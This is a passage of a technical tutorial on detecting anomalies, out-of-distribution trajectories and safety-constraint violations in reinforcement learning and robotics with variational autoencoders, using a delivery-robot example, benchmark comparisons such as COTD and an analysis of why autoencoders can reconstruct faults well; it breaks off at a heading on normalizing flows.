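# Detecting anomalies and constraint violations in sequential decision-making with deep generative models

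## What makes a trajectory anomalous, out of distribution or unsafe?

Anomaly detection means finding data that differ substantially from what is normal. Banks use it to look for fraud, and factories use it to look for production errors. In sequential decision-making, the data come from a system, such as a robot, vehicle or software agent, that repeatedly observes its surroundings and acts. The record of states and actions from one run is called a *trajectory*. A monitor can compare each new trajectory with earlier, normal ones and raise an alarm when the difference grows too large. One way to measure that difference is with deep generative models, which are neural networks that learn the probability distribution of their training data.

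Operators want such a monitor to detect when a machine has entered conditions nobody prepared it for, and when it does something unsafe. A single alarm often will not serve both purposes.

### The decision process and the cost limit

The state of a robot that delivers parcels in an office building is a list of numbers, such as its position, its speed and the distance to the nearest person. Its action is a command to the wheels. The standard description of such a system is a *Markov decision process* (MDP). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward $r(s,a)$ (here, points for delivered parcels) and the *transition dynamics* $T(s' \mid s,a)$, which give the probability of each next state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. The *policy* $\pi(a \mid s)$, usually a neural network, chooses the action.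 Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a policy by trial and error to collect reward, while imitation learning trains it to copy demonstrations.

Together these parts fix how probable any trajectory is. If $\mu$ is the distribution of starting states, a trajectory $\tau$ of $H$ steps has the density

$$p(\tau) = \mu(s_1)\prod_{t=1}^{H} \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\, T(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t).$$

A change in any factor changes which trajectories are likely. A new depot changes $\mu$, a software update changes $\pi$ and a wet floor changes $T$. A robot rarely has direct access to the state and works from sensor readings, so a disturbance of the readings can also change the recorded trajectory. *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning* (Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues, 2024) uses the term *sensory anomaly* for a disturbance of the readings alone (e.g. from a dirty lens) and *semantic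 anomaly* for a change in the dynamics (e.g. from a wet floor).

The reward covers safety only if someone includes it. A *constrained* MDP therefore adds a cost $c(s,a)$ and a limit $\kappa$. Suppose the robot incurs a cost of 1 for every second it spends within half a metre of a person, and let $C(\tau)$ be the total over a trip. In the common formulation, which *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses, a policy is feasible if its expected total cost stays within the limit: $\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}[C(\tau)] \le \kappa$. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) allows for several costs, each with its own limit.

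This condition applies to the policy, whereas a monitor watches single trips. Suppose the limit is 5, and nine trips in ten have a cost of 0 while the tenth has a cost of 40. The average is 4, so the policy is feasible, even though the robot spends 40 seconds close behind someone on one trip in ten. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) compares seven formulations. Some bound an expected cost, either over the whole episode or at each step. Another bounds the probability of ever entering an unsafe state. The strictest require the cost to stay within its limit with probability one. A single breach shows that a policy fails a probability-one constraint, but showing that it fails an expectation or probability bound takes data from many trips. Here *constraint violation* means an individual state, action or trajectory that breaks a stated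 limit, whether or not the policy as a whole is feasible.

### Unusual and unsafe are different properties

A trajectory is *out of distribution* (OOD) if it comes from a different distribution than the training data of the policy or the detector. It is *anomalous* if it departs from behaviour that someone has defined as normal. Authors often use "OOD detection" and "anomaly detection" interchangeably, which Nasvytis and colleagues attribute partly to the absence of labels. Work on image classification can reserve "OOD" for inputs from a new class, but RL data have no classes.

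Treating "anomalous" and "out of distribution" (OOD) as synonyms usually does little harm, because the training log also serves as the definition of normal. The difference matters when the log doesn't match what the operator considers normal. If half of the logged trips come from a robot with a sticking wheel, a sticking wheel is in distribution, but the operator would still call it a fault. An ordinary Sunday trip is OOD if the log covers only weekdays, though nobody would call it a fault. It is also impossible to tell from a single trip which distribution produced it, since a one-in-a-thousand event may well come from the training distribution. Detectors therefore use a substitute, typically low probability density under a model of the training data.

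Whether a trip breaks a limit is a separate matter again, and the delivery robot can supply an example for every combination.

| | Keeps to the half-metre limit | Breaks the limit |
|---|---|---|
| **Usual** | The robot follows the main corridor and gives people a metre of room. | Every morning the robot squeezes past the queue at the lift, 30 centimetres from people's legs. The training log is full of such trips. |
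| **Unusual** | Painters have closed the corridor, and the robot makes a slow detour through the lobby. | A wheel motor jams at full power and the robot swerves into a group of visitors. |

Safety engineers for automated driving use a similar grid. According to *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023), the ISO 21448 standard sorts driving scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous, and the goal is to shrink the set that is both unknown and hazardous. The two grids match only loosely, because an engineer can know about a hazard that hardly ever occurs.

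An anomaly score helps place a trajectory in a row of this table but, by itself, not in a column, so a detector can raise alarms about harmless detours. Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025), in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, object to pure OOD detectors because they fire on any novel situation, including those that the policy can handle. Their own system raises an alarm only when the observations are unfamiliar and the policy's sampled actions are also unusually scattered. It predicts task failure, which is distinct from both anomaly and constraint violation. A robot that parks in a corner with its parcel has failed its task without breaking any limit. Müller, Illium and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Anomaly Detection in Reinforcement Learning*, also call it a common misconception that all anomalies are dangerous, but they add that nobody can judge the danger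 of an anomaly without first detecting it.

The morning trips that squeeze past the lift are the more troubling case. A better density model does not help, because the more accurately it learns the log, the more normal those trips appear.

Some researchers would define OOD in terms of competence. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Anomaly Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, define abnormal states as those beyond the scope of the policy. Sinha, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics*, argue that roboticists should reason about the competence of the whole system. On this view, a new poster on the wall hardly matters if it confuses the robot's camera network but leaves its navigation unaffected. That seems the right goal for an operator, but it is harder to measure because nobody can list in advance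 the novel situations that a policy will handle.

### Why a system that acts needs its own treatment

Müller and colleagues argue that an agent differs from an image classifier because its actions affect what it observes next. In their example, an agent drives over a shelf that somebody has moved. Products fall off, block the way and damage the agent, so its own actions have turned a small anomaly into a series of larger ones. Müller and colleagues criticize most work on RL for ignoring this feedback and testing detectors on added noise or upside-down images, which a conventional image detector could probably have caught.

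Their position paper has no experiments, but the design of a later benchmark supports its main point. In *OOD-RL-Bench*, Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) could imitate a noisy sensor by editing recorded trajectories. They had to apply a stuck actuator fault during a live run, because a wrong action leads to states that the original recording does not contain.

The loop also makes alarms harder to interpret. Late in a trajectory that has gone wrong, almost everything looks unusual, but most of what looks unusual is a result of the problem and reveals little about its cause.

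### Unfamiliar states and changed environments

Prashant, Easwaran and colleagues (2025) distinguish two cases in *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation*. In *state-based OOD execution*, the agent reaches a state that it met too rarely in training, as when the delivery robot enters the loading bay for the first time. In *environment-based OOD execution*, the environment's transition function differs from that of the training environment, as when the robot slides along a familiar corridor that the cleaners have just waxed.

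The two cases need different tests. Some detectors measure how uncertain the agent's estimate of future reward is in the current state. This can work in the loading bay but does little in the waxed corridor, where thousands of earlier trips have made the estimate steady. Others predict the next state and compare the prediction with what happens. These detect the wax, but according to Prashant and colleagues such models do not account for having hardly any data about the loading bay, and if the floor there behaves like any other floor, the predictions may even be right.

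Prashant and colleagues want a single criterion for both. They compare the next state $s_2$ with the next state that the training data would lead one to expect, and count the transition as OOD when

$$\mathbb{P}\big(\mathbb{E}_{T_{\text{train}}(s \mid s_1,\pi(s_1))}[s] \neq s_2\big) > \delta,$$

where $\delta$ is a tolerance. Taken literally this is too strict for continuous states, because almost every next state differs from the average by some small amount. Their detector avoids the problem by measuring an error instead: a variational autoencoder, a network that encodes its input and rebuilds it, reconstructs the next state given the current one, and a large *reconstruction error* counts as evidence.

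The criterion also covers transitions that are random by nature, which is more debatable. For example, if a lift takes the robot to the second or the fourth floor with equal probability, the average destination is the third floor, where the lift never stops. Every ride would therefore count as OOD, however many rides the training data contain. Prashant and colleagues intend this, since they want a warning wherever the outcome of an action is very uncertain. But such a ride is in distribution in the ordinary sense, and a designer who adopts the criterion should expect alarms about it.

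The division between state and environment anomalies also does not exactly match the one between sensory and semantic anomalies. A dirty lens leaves the true dynamics unchanged, but it changes how one camera reading follows from another, and a detector that uses those readings will detect that change. Prashant and colleagues classify disturbed inputs and outputs as environment anomalies.

### From a single state to the whole trip

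Mittag and colleagues describe a detector as a function that takes a trajectory and returns one score per time step, $(z_0, \dots, z_{T-1})$, where a larger $z_t$ means more evidence of an anomaly at step $t$. The designer chooses how much of the trajectory to use for each score, and that choice limits which faults the detector can find.

| Level | What the score measures | A fault that shows up | A fault that can stay hidden |
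|---|---|---|---|
| Single state | How common $s_t$ is | The robot stands in a stairwell | It brakes hard in an empty corridor |
| State-action pair | How common $a_t$ is in $s_t$ | The needless braking | The wheels slip after a normal command |
| Transition | How well $s_{t+1}$ fits $s_t$ and $a_t$ | The slipping wheels | A smudged lens shifts every reading slightly |
| Window of steps | How well recent steps fit together | The smudged lens | A long detour made of ordinary stretches |
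| Whole trajectory | How well the trip resembles normal trips | The detour | A few bad seconds in a long normal trip |

Whether a fault can be detected can depend on the level at which we check for it. Suppose a robot's position readings arrive one second late. Each reading is still a place where the robot really was, at a speed it really had, so a check on single states will pass all of them. Only comparing the readings with the commands reveals the fault, because when the robot turns left, the readings show it going straight for another second. Even checking at the right level doesn't guarantee detection. Mittag and colleagues included delays of up to ten steps in their benchmark, and the best of their eight detectors, which predicts the next state from the current state and action, told delayed readings from clean ones only moderately well.

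The smudged lens comes from Nasvytis and colleagues, who point out that dirt on a camera produces a run of readings with the same systematic error, where most earlier tests had used independent random noise. They simulate it with an autoregressive process,

$$Y_t = \phi Y_{t-1} + \varepsilon_t,$$

in which $Y_t$ is the error at step $t$ and $\varepsilon_t$ is fresh noise. With $\phi = 0.95$, a value that they use for illustration, 95% of each error carries over into the next. A one-step prediction copes badly with this. It starts from a reading that is already displaced, predicts a next reading that is displaced by nearly the same amount, and so finds almost nothing wrong. The evidence lies in the fact that the errors all lean the same way, and only a score that covers several steps can pick that up.

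Detecting detours requires examining a still longer stretch of the trajectory. *OIL-AD* (Wang, Erfani and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of taxi drivers who take a roundabout route to raise the fare. Each turn could occur on an honest trip, but the actions taken together do not serve the normal goal. The method learns the value of each state and action from normal trajectories. It then checks whether the chosen actions are the best available and whether the value of the states rises during the trip, as it should as a vehicle nears its destination. It applies these checks to a sliding window, so it can detect a detour before the trip ends.

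Besides requiring that wait, scoring whole trajectories leaves fewer examples to learn from. A thousand trips of 500 steps each provide half a million states but only a thousand trajectories, which is not many for learning what a normal trip looks like.

### What a generative model contributes

A generative model learns the distribution of its training data well enough to produce new, similar examples, whereas a classifier learns the boundary between labelled groups. After training on the delivery robot's log, a generative model could produce plausible trips that never took place. A monitor instead uses the model to compute how well a real trip fits the learned distribution. If the model provides a density, the usual score is $z = -\log p(x)$, which is high for improbable inputs. Normalizing flows compute the density directly by mapping the data to a simple distribution through invertible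 steps. With a variational autoencoder, the score can use a bound on the density or the reconstruction error.

Designers usually train these models on normal data alone, mostly because they have little choice. Römer and colleagues note that producing failures on purpose would often endanger the robot and its surroundings, and that the range of possible failures is too large for any labelled dataset to cover. Müller and colleagues argue that ordinary supervised learning is ruled out for anomalies in general, because normal data are easy to obtain but an exhaustive set of anomalies cannot be collected. Some detectors do learn from recorded failures, as Römer and colleagues mention. A classifier trained on jammed wheels should become good at detecting them, but it may not help detect a moved shelf.

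Without examples of faults, what counts as normal depends on which trips go into the log. Römer and colleagues include only successful runs. If someone had measured the distances, the delivery robot's operator could also remove every trip that broke the half-metre limit, so that the model would no longer learn the squeeze past the lift as normal behaviour.

### How to read the test results

Researchers test a detector on trajectories for which they know when the fault began. They most often summarize the results with the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which is the probability that a randomly chosen anomalous case scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one. A value of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance, and anything lower means that the detector tends to score normal cases above anomalous ones. Prashant and colleagues tested an uncertainty-based detector on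 Ant, a simulated four-legged robot. Its AUROC was 0.877 on unfamiliar states but 0.376 when they changed the physical parameters of the simulation. Averaging the two scores would hide the fact that the detector did worse than chance on the changed parameters.

AUROC involves no alarm threshold, but a monitor in use must have one. The *false-positive rate* is the share of normal cases that score above the threshold. Researchers often report it at the threshold that catches 95% of the anomalous cases. A rate of zero is ideal, and a detector with a rate near 0.95 is useless because it flags normal and anomalous cases equally often. It also matters whether the rate applies to steps or to trips. At a rate of 1% per step, a normal trip of 500 steps would have a 99% chance of at least one false alarm if the scores were independent. Neighbouring scores tend to rise and fall together, so the real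 chance will be lower, but it can still be far too high for a building with a fleet of robots. Müller and colleagues warn of alert fatigue for this reason.

*Detection delay* is the number of steps between the start of the anomaly and the first alarm after it. A detector that raises an alarm at every step has a delay of zero, so the delay means little without the false-positive rate. The average delay also depends on how runs without an alarm are counted. In the simulated lunar lander benchmark by Mittag and colleagues, the fault begins 334 steps before the end of a full-length run, and a run without any alarm counts as a delay of 334. An average close to 334 therefore suggests that the detector raised no alarm in many of the runs.

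A detector can do well on one measure and badly on another. In that benchmark, the model that predicts the next state had the best average AUROC, 0.874, but took an average of 272 steps to raise an alarm, because its threshold was the highest score it had produced on held-out normal data. A detector based on statistics over a window of steps had an AUROC of 0.839 and an average delay of 49 steps. For a delivery robot that takes ten steps a second, these delays are about 27 and 5 seconds.

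## How does a variational autoencoder score a trajectory?

An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses its input through a narrow middle layer and then rebuilds it. The first half, the *encoder*, turns a state of, say, twenty readings into a few numbers, the *latent variable* $z$. The second half, the *decoder*, turns $z$ back into twenty readings. An autoencoder trained on the delivery robot's log should rebuild ordinary states well and strange ones badly, so the difference between a state and its reconstruction can serve as an anomaly score. A variational autoencoder (VAE) replaces the single numbers with probability distributions, which gives the designer several scores to choose from.

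### The evidence lower bound

For each input $x$, the encoder of a VAE outputs a mean $\mu$ and a variance $\sigma^2$, which define a normal distribution $q(z \mid x)$. The program draws $z$ from this distribution. The decoder then outputs a mean and a variance for each reading, which define a distribution $p(x \mid z)$ over inputs. The model also has a *prior* $p(z)$, the distribution of $z$ before any input arrives, which is usually the standard normal distribution, with mean 0 and variance 1.

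The prior and the decoder together give every input a density, $p(x) = \int p(x \mid z)\,p(z)\,dz$. The usual score, $-\log p(x)$, is out of reach here, because the integral runs over every possible $z$ and has no closed form. Bayes' rule offers a way round this. For any $z$, $\log p(x) = \log p(x \mid z) + \log p(z) - \log p(z \mid x)$, and averaging over values of $z$ from the encoder gives

$$\log p(x) = \mathbb{E}_{q(z \mid x)}[\log p(x \mid z)] - \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z \mid x)\,\|\,p(z)\big) + \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z \mid x)\,\|\,p(z \mid x)\big).$$

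The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much one distribution differs from another. It is never negative, and it is zero when the two are equal. The last term is the KL divergence between the encoder's output and the true posterior $p(z \mid x)$, which is intractable. Because this term is never negative, dropping it leaves a lower bound on $\log p(x)$, called the *evidence lower bound* (ELBO). The ELBO is a reconstruction term minus a KL term, and training adjusts the encoder and decoder to raise it on normal data.

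The reconstruction term favours a latent variable that carries a lot of information about the input, while the KL term favours one that carries little, as Templin et al. (2023) explain in *Anomaly detection in aeronautics data with quantum-compatible discrete deep generative model*. In their detectors for commercial-flight data, they multiply the KL term by a weight $\beta$ and tune $\beta$ for the best detection.

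### One case in numbers

With a single latent variable and a standard normal prior, the KL term is

$$\mathrm{KL} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\mu^2 + \sigma^2 - 1 - \ln \sigma^2\right).$$

If the encoder outputs a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 0.25, the KL divergence from a standard normal prior is $\tfrac{1}{2}(0.25 + 0.25 - 1 + 1.386) = 0.443$ nats, the unit used with natural logarithms.

Suppose the reconstruction term scores a single reading, the robot's speed in standardized units. The decoder outputs a mean of 1.2 and a variance of 0.25, which for simplicity are the same for every draw of $z$. A normal speed of 1.0 has a log density of $-\tfrac{1}{2}[\ln(2\pi \times 0.25) + 0.2^2/0.25] = -0.31$. If a motor fault raises the speed to 3.2, the log density falls to $-8.23$. An encoder maps many different inputs to the same output, so these two states can share one.

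The last case is a different kind of fault, in which the encoder outputs a mean of 4 and the decoder rebuilds the speed exactly, with the same variances as before. The table reverses signs where necessary so that a higher score always means more anomalous.

| State | Squared error | Negative reconstruction term | KL term | Negative bound | Distance of $\mu$ from 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.04 | 0.31 | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
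| Fault, badly rebuilt | 4.00 | 8.23 | 0.44 | 8.67 | 0.5 |
| Fault, exactly rebuilt | 0.00 | 0.23 | 8.32 | 8.54 | 4.0 |

The squared error and the reconstruction term both rank the exactly reconstructed fault as more normal than the normal state. The distance in latent space misses the badly reconstructed fault. Only the full bound detects both faults in this example.

### Four ways to score a state

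The simplest score is the squared reconstruction error, which also works with an ordinary autoencoder. It adds up mismatches in metres, degrees and amperes, so the designer has to choose a weight for each. An and Cho (2015), in *Variational Autoencoder based Anomaly Detection using Reconstruction Probability*, object that there is no universal way to choose those weights. They draw several values of $z$ from the encoder, compute the density of the input under the decoder's output for each, and average the densities. They describe this average, which they call the *reconstruction probability*, as an estimate of the reconstruction term, although that term averages the logarithms of the densities.

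The advantage is that the decoder's variance sets the tolerance for each signal. If the distance to the nearest person fluctuates widely during normal trips, the decoder learns a large variance for it, and even a large mismatch has little effect on the score. The motor temperature hardly varies, so a small mismatch affects the score heavily.

For continuous readings, the decoder gives a probability density, which depends on the units of measurement. Recording a position in centimetres instead of metres lowers its log density by about 4.6, even though the robot's behaviour is the same. An and Cho therefore overstate the case when they claim that a 1% probability means the same for any data, which would make thresholds easy to set. Mittag and colleagues similarly warn against treating the reconstruction error as a calibrated probability of abnormality.

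To test their score, An and Cho trained on nine of the ten handwritten digits in MNIST and treated the remaining digit as the anomaly. The VAE had a higher AUROC than an autoencoder scored by reconstruction error for nine of the ten choices of anomalous digit, for example 0.917 against 0.825 for zero. On network-intrusion data, where they trained only on normal traffic, the VAE's AUROC was clearly higher for one type of attack (0.795 against 0.727) and within 0.004 of the autoencoder's for the other three. The two networks also had different designs, so the differences in AUROC can't be attributed to the score alone.

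The full bound adds the KL term, which penalizes inputs whose latent distribution lies far from the prior. Of the four scores, this one is closest to $-\log p(x)$, but the size of the gap is uncertain for unusual inputs because training tightens the bound only on normal data. Even an exact density can mislead, as a later section explains.

A designer can also ignore the decoder and score an input by its position in latent space, using either its distance from the centre or the density of normal inputs around it. This can work much better than reconstruction. *Structural Attention-Based Recurrent Variational Autoencoder for Highway Vehicle Anomaly Detection* (Chakraborty, Ji and colleagues, 2023) cites results for a graph-based autoencoder on simulated highway traffic. The autoencoder's AUROC was 0.748 with the reconstruction loss and 0.863 with a density estimate over its latent space.

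A VAE can also fail badly at detecting anomalies. Oyedotun and Aouada (2022), in *A Closer Look at Autoencoders for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection*, plotted the latent variables of several autoencoders on the ionosphere dataset. The anomalies lay at the extreme ends of the ordinary autoencoder's latent space, but spread through the centre of the VAE's. Oyedotun and Aouada suspect that the Gaussian prior causes this by forcing the latent space to be continuous. The VAE also did worse when anomalies were detected by reconstruction error, catching about 55% of them compared with about 96% for the ordinary autoencoder.

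That was the VAE's worst result on five small tables of static data. It was competitive on the other four and came first on one of them. A *contractive* autoencoder did best on four of the five. It has no explicit latent distribution and instead penalizes latent variables that react strongly to small changes in the input. A probabilistic interpretation of the latent space is probably not enough reason to choose a VAE.

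### From states to sequences

A VAE that scores one state at a time cannot use earlier states as context. This matters because a motor current that is normal on a ramp may indicate a fault on a level floor. The easiest remedy is to join the last few steps into one input, called a window. However, Park, Hoshi and Kemp (2017) note in *A Multimodal Anomaly Detector for Robot-Assisted Feeding Using an LSTM-based Variational Autoencoder* that this approach does not represent dependencies between neighbouring windows.

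They instead used a recurrent network, which carries a memory from one step to the next. Long short-term memory (LSTM) is a common type. Their robot brought food to a person's mouth and checked for anomalies 20 times a second. At each check, the encoder combined its memory with 17 signals, including joint torques, the force on the spoon, sound and the position of the mouth, and output a distribution over three latent variables. The score was the negative log density of the current signals under the decoder's output distribution.

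Park and colleagues also used the fact that a feeding movement has a beginning and an end. The centre of their prior shifts steadily as the task progresses, whereas the usual prior stays centred at zero. Their alarm threshold also varies, because some phases of the movement are harder to reconstruct even when nothing is wrong. A regression model estimates the normal score for the current latent state, and the robot raises an alarm when the actual score exceeds that estimate by a fixed margin.

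The test data came from 352 feeding runs with eight able-bodied people. Of these runs, 160 contained one of twelve kinds of anomaly, such as a collision with the spoon. Park and colleagues trained their detector on seven people at a time and tested it on the eighth. Its AUROC was 0.871, compared with 0.808 for a recurrent autoencoder without the variational part and 0.801 for a conventional autoencoder on windows of three steps. The detectors differ in several design choices, so the gain doesn't show how much the variational part contributes.

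The highway detector that Chakraborty and colleagues built in 2023 cuts each drive into overlapping windows of 15 steps and runs a recurrent encoder through each window. Attention layers, which learn how much weight to give each input, process information about nearby vehicles and the lanes that a vehicle may legally enter. A learned matrix moves the latent distribution one step ahead, and the decoder predicts the vehicle's next position. A vehicle's score at each step is the error between its predicted and actual positions, averaged over the windows that contain the step. The scene's score is the largest error among its vehicles.

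Prediction has an advantage over reconstruction because the network can't copy the answer from its input. On this dataset, a basic recurrent autoencoder had an AUROC of 0.562 with reconstruction, while a version that predicts the next step averaged 0.725. However, two of the prediction version's ten training runs ended at about 0.45.

The full model reached an overall AUROC of 0.870, but a version without the variational part reached 0.872 and varied less between training runs. The lane information probably helped most. For wrong-way driving, the AUROC was 0.993, compared with 0.732 for the latent-density detector, which has no map. A formula that assumes every vehicle keeps its last velocity, and needs no training, achieved 0.831 overall. At the threshold that catches 95% of the anomalous steps, the full model also flagged 58% of the normal ones.

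Templin et al. point out that recurrent encoders take a lot of computation to train on data with many signals and may overlook short-term patterns. They therefore went back to windows and processed them with convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters along each window.

### Conditioning on the previous state

In a Markov decision process the model doesn't need a long memory, so a simpler option is a *conditional* VAE, which gives the encoder $q(z \mid x, y)$ and the decoder $p(x \mid z, y)$ an additional input $y$. Prashant and colleagues let $x$ be the next state $s_2$ and $y$ the current state $s_1$, so the same $s_2$ can score low after one state and high after another. They call the detector COTD, for "CVAE-based OOD Transition Detector".

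COTD does not take the action as an input. It trains on transitions that the finished policy produces, so $s_1$ already determines the action, or at least its distribution. A policy update can therefore change the scores even if the environment stays the same.

COTD uses five conditional VAEs that start from different random weights. Each can represent only a Gaussian distribution of next states, but Prashant and colleagues expect several together to come closer to the true distribution. During operation, each VAE rebuilds $s_2$, and the program compares the five squared errors with a threshold from a calibration set of errors recorded in the training environment. It raises an alarm only if all five errors reach the threshold. Prashant and colleagues claim that this rule guarantees a detection rate, a claim examined in a later section. Requiring all five to agree reduces false alarms. Adding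 networks reduces them further, but each addition helps less and slows detection.

The COTD experiments used four standard simulations: LunarLander (landing a spacecraft), Ant (a four-legged robot), Pendulum (swinging a rod upright) and CartPole (balancing a pole on a cart). Each had 2,000 test episodes. In 1,000 of them, the environment was the same as in training. In another 500, random disturbances altered the agent's actions, and in the other 500, the physical parameters took random values. Pendulum's gravity, for instance, could take any value from 0.1 to 50, and its training value was 10. Some of the altered episodes must therefore have been almost normal, so a perfect AUROC was probably impossible.

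Prashant and colleagues used the unaltered episodes to measure false alarms and to test for unfamiliar states. In the second test, they compared transitions around frequently visited, predictable states with transitions around rare, unpredictable ones, such as very high speeds in Pendulum.

The table compares COTD with four other detectors. PEDM predicts the next state with an ensemble of probabilistic models. DEXTER, by Nasvytis and colleagues, extracts features from a stretch of the time series. MC-DC and UBOOD measure uncertainty by switching off random parts of a network and recording how much its output varies. A dash means that Prashant and colleagues considered the detector unsuited to the task.

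| Environment | Test | COTD | PEDM | DEXTER | MC-DC | UBOOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LunarLander | Unfamiliar states | 0.852 | – | – | 0.610 | 0.850 |
| | Changed parameters | 0.714 | 0.632 | 0.581 | 0.548 | 0.583 |
| | Disturbed actions | 0.809 | 0.663 | 0.733 | – | – |
| | Overall | 0.807 | 0.648 | 0.657 | 0.589 | 0.761 |
| Ant | Unfamiliar states | 0.936 | – | – | 0.606 | 0.877 |
| | Changed parameters | 0.860 | 0.853 | 0.512 | 0.641 | 0.376 |
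| | Disturbed actions | 0.768 | 0.744 | 0.829 | – | – |
| | Overall | 0.875 | 0.799 | 0.671 | 0.624 | 0.627 |
| Pendulum | Unfamiliar states | 0.797 | – | – | 0.598 | 0.823 |
| | Changed parameters | 0.696 | 0.700 | 0.579 | 0.625 | 0.614 |
| | Disturbed actions | 0.770 | 0.712 | 0.814 | – | – |
| | Overall | 0.765 | 0.706 | 0.697 | 0.607 | 0.753 |
| CartPole | Unfamiliar states | 0.771 | – | – | 0.694 | 0.755 |
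| | Changed parameters | 0.737 | 0.647 | 0.633 | 0.750 | 0.669 |
| | Disturbed actions | 0.757 | 0.733 | 0.779 | – | – |
| | Overall | 0.759 | 0.691 | 0.706 | 0.713 | 0.725 |

COTD has the best overall value in all four environments, but the overall values are not calculated consistently. For PEDM and DEXTER, they exclude unfamiliar states, where COTD has its highest values. If we average only changed parameters and disturbed actions, COTD still leads, by about 0.10 over DEXTER in LunarLander but by only 0.015 over PEDM in Ant. UBOOD's overall value gives unfamiliar states twice the weight of changed parameters in LunarLander but is a plain average in Ant. Double weight would raise its Ant value from 0.627 to 0.710, still well below COTD's.

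COTD loses six of the twelve comparisons on individual tests. In Pendulum it loses all three, each to a different detector, but still ranks first overall there because no competitor does well on every test. DEXTER beats it on disturbed actions in every environment except LunarLander, probably because DEXTER uses many steps, over which small disturbances add up, while COTD scores one transition at a time. Prashant and colleagues mention that pairing $s_1$ with the state two steps later made detection more accurate but delayed it.

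So the reason to choose COTD is its breadth, which matters to an operator who doesn't know what will go wrong. The table doesn't show how much scores vary over repeated training runs, so differences of a few thousandths, such as 0.852 against 0.850, mean little.

### When the decoder rebuilds a fault

COTD, like most of the detectors above, relies on the assumption that a network trained on normal data will reconstruct anomalies poorly. The training objective does not directly enforce this, because it rewards low error on normal inputs without directly constraining the error on other inputs. According to *Wasserstein normalized autoencoder for anomaly detection* (2025), the reconstruction error should ideally rise as the density of the training data falls. This relation fails for outliers that the network reconstructs well.

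A VAE can reconstruct an anomaly well if the anomaly shares features with the training data. In An and Cho's digit test, the VAE's AUROC was 0.136, far below chance, when 1 was the anomalous digit. The VAE had learned to draw vertical strokes from 4s, 7s and 9s, so it reconstructed the unfamiliar 1s, which are single vertical strokes, better than most of the digits in its training data.

The fullest analysis comes from Bouman and Heskes (2025), in *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable*. They begin with principal component analysis, which works like an autoencoder without non-linear layers. It keeps the $d$ directions in which the data vary most, the columns of a matrix $V_d$, and rebuilds an input $a$ as $aV_dV_d^T$. Any input of the form $a = cV_d^T$ then comes back unchanged, because the columns are orthonormal and $V_d^TV_d$ is the identity matrix:

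$$aV_dV_d^T = cV_d^TV_dV_d^T = cV_d^T = a.$$

The error is zero however large $c$ is. A point that starts at the edge of the normal data and moves outwards along these directions can therefore get arbitrarily far from every training example without any reconstruction error. The same holds for a fully trained linear autoencoder, which learns the same directions.

For example, when the delivery robot drives straight, its two wheels turn at equal speed, so the logged speeds lie on a diagonal line. A linear autoencoder with one latent variable learns that line and will detect a single slipping wheel. But if a software fault drives both wheels at twenty times the normal speed, the pair of readings still lies on the line, so the reconstruction error is zero.

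Non-linear networks can have the same problem. Most use the ReLU activation, which passes positive values on and sets negative ones to zero. Bouman and Heskes argue that no further units switch on or off beyond the edge of the training data, so the network acts as a linear map there. They trained small autoencoders on artificial two-dimensional data and found regions of near-perfect reconstruction well outside the data. When the data formed two clusters, such a region could also appear between them. Sigmoid activations, which level off for large inputs, prevented the problem at the outer edge of the data but left a band of low reconstruction error between the clusters.

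They then looked for the same failure in images. They trained a convolutional autoencoder with two latent variables on the digits 4, 5 and 7, and searched the latent space for points where the decoded image had a low reconstruction error. One such image resembled none of the digits, yet its error was 0.014, while the lowest error for any training image was 8.47. A network trained on the digits 0 and 1 produced a mixture of the two with an error of 0.022, while the minimum for the real digits was 1.61. The low error was harmless in another region, which decoded to 1s drawn at an unusual slant that anybody would accept as normal.

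These experiments prove that such inputs exist, but they are weaker evidence of how often real faults will resemble them, because Bouman and Heskes deliberately looked for bad cases. They also used ordinary autoencoders, whereas a VAE has some protection if its score includes the KL term. In the wheel example, a linear encoder would place the runaway robot far from the centre of the latent space, much like the exactly rebuilt fault in the numerical example above. The KL term helps less with inputs that lie between two normal clusters, because their latent variables may lie near the centre. Bouman and Heskes likewise conclude from their experiments that distances and densities in latent space do not always detect anomalies.

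*When Does Unsupervised Learning Succeed or Fail?* (2026) interprets both failures, outside the data and between the clusters, as signs that the network has learned to rebuild too broad a range of inputs. It also identifies the opposite failure, in which the network loses directions of variation that belong to only one part of the normal data. For example, if only lift rides involve vertical motion, an autoencoder that has discarded that direction would give ordinary lift rides a high score. Narrowing what a network can rebuild may therefore replace missed faults with false alarms. Bouman and Heskes report a similar drawback in one earlier remedy, a memory module that limited reconstruction outside the data but also made reconstruction much worse in general.

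Bouman and Heskes found that whether this failure appeared depended partly on the random starting weights and the choice of digits, and that a region of low error could vanish in one round of training and return in the next. This is a problem for COTD, which raises an alarm only when all five networks have a large error. If even one network happens to rebuild a fault well, COTD misses it.

Good results on held-out normal trips can't rule this out, because those trips contain no faults. Bouman and Heskes recommend searching for abnormal inputs with a low error before relying on an autoencoder. A grid search is enough with two latent variables. For larger latent spaces, they suggest an optimization method that adjusts the latent variables step by step until they decode to such inputs. For the delivery robot, an engineer would then have to check whether any of the states the search finds, such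 as both wheels racing at the same speed, could really occur.

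## How do normalizing flows and flow matching score a trajectory?

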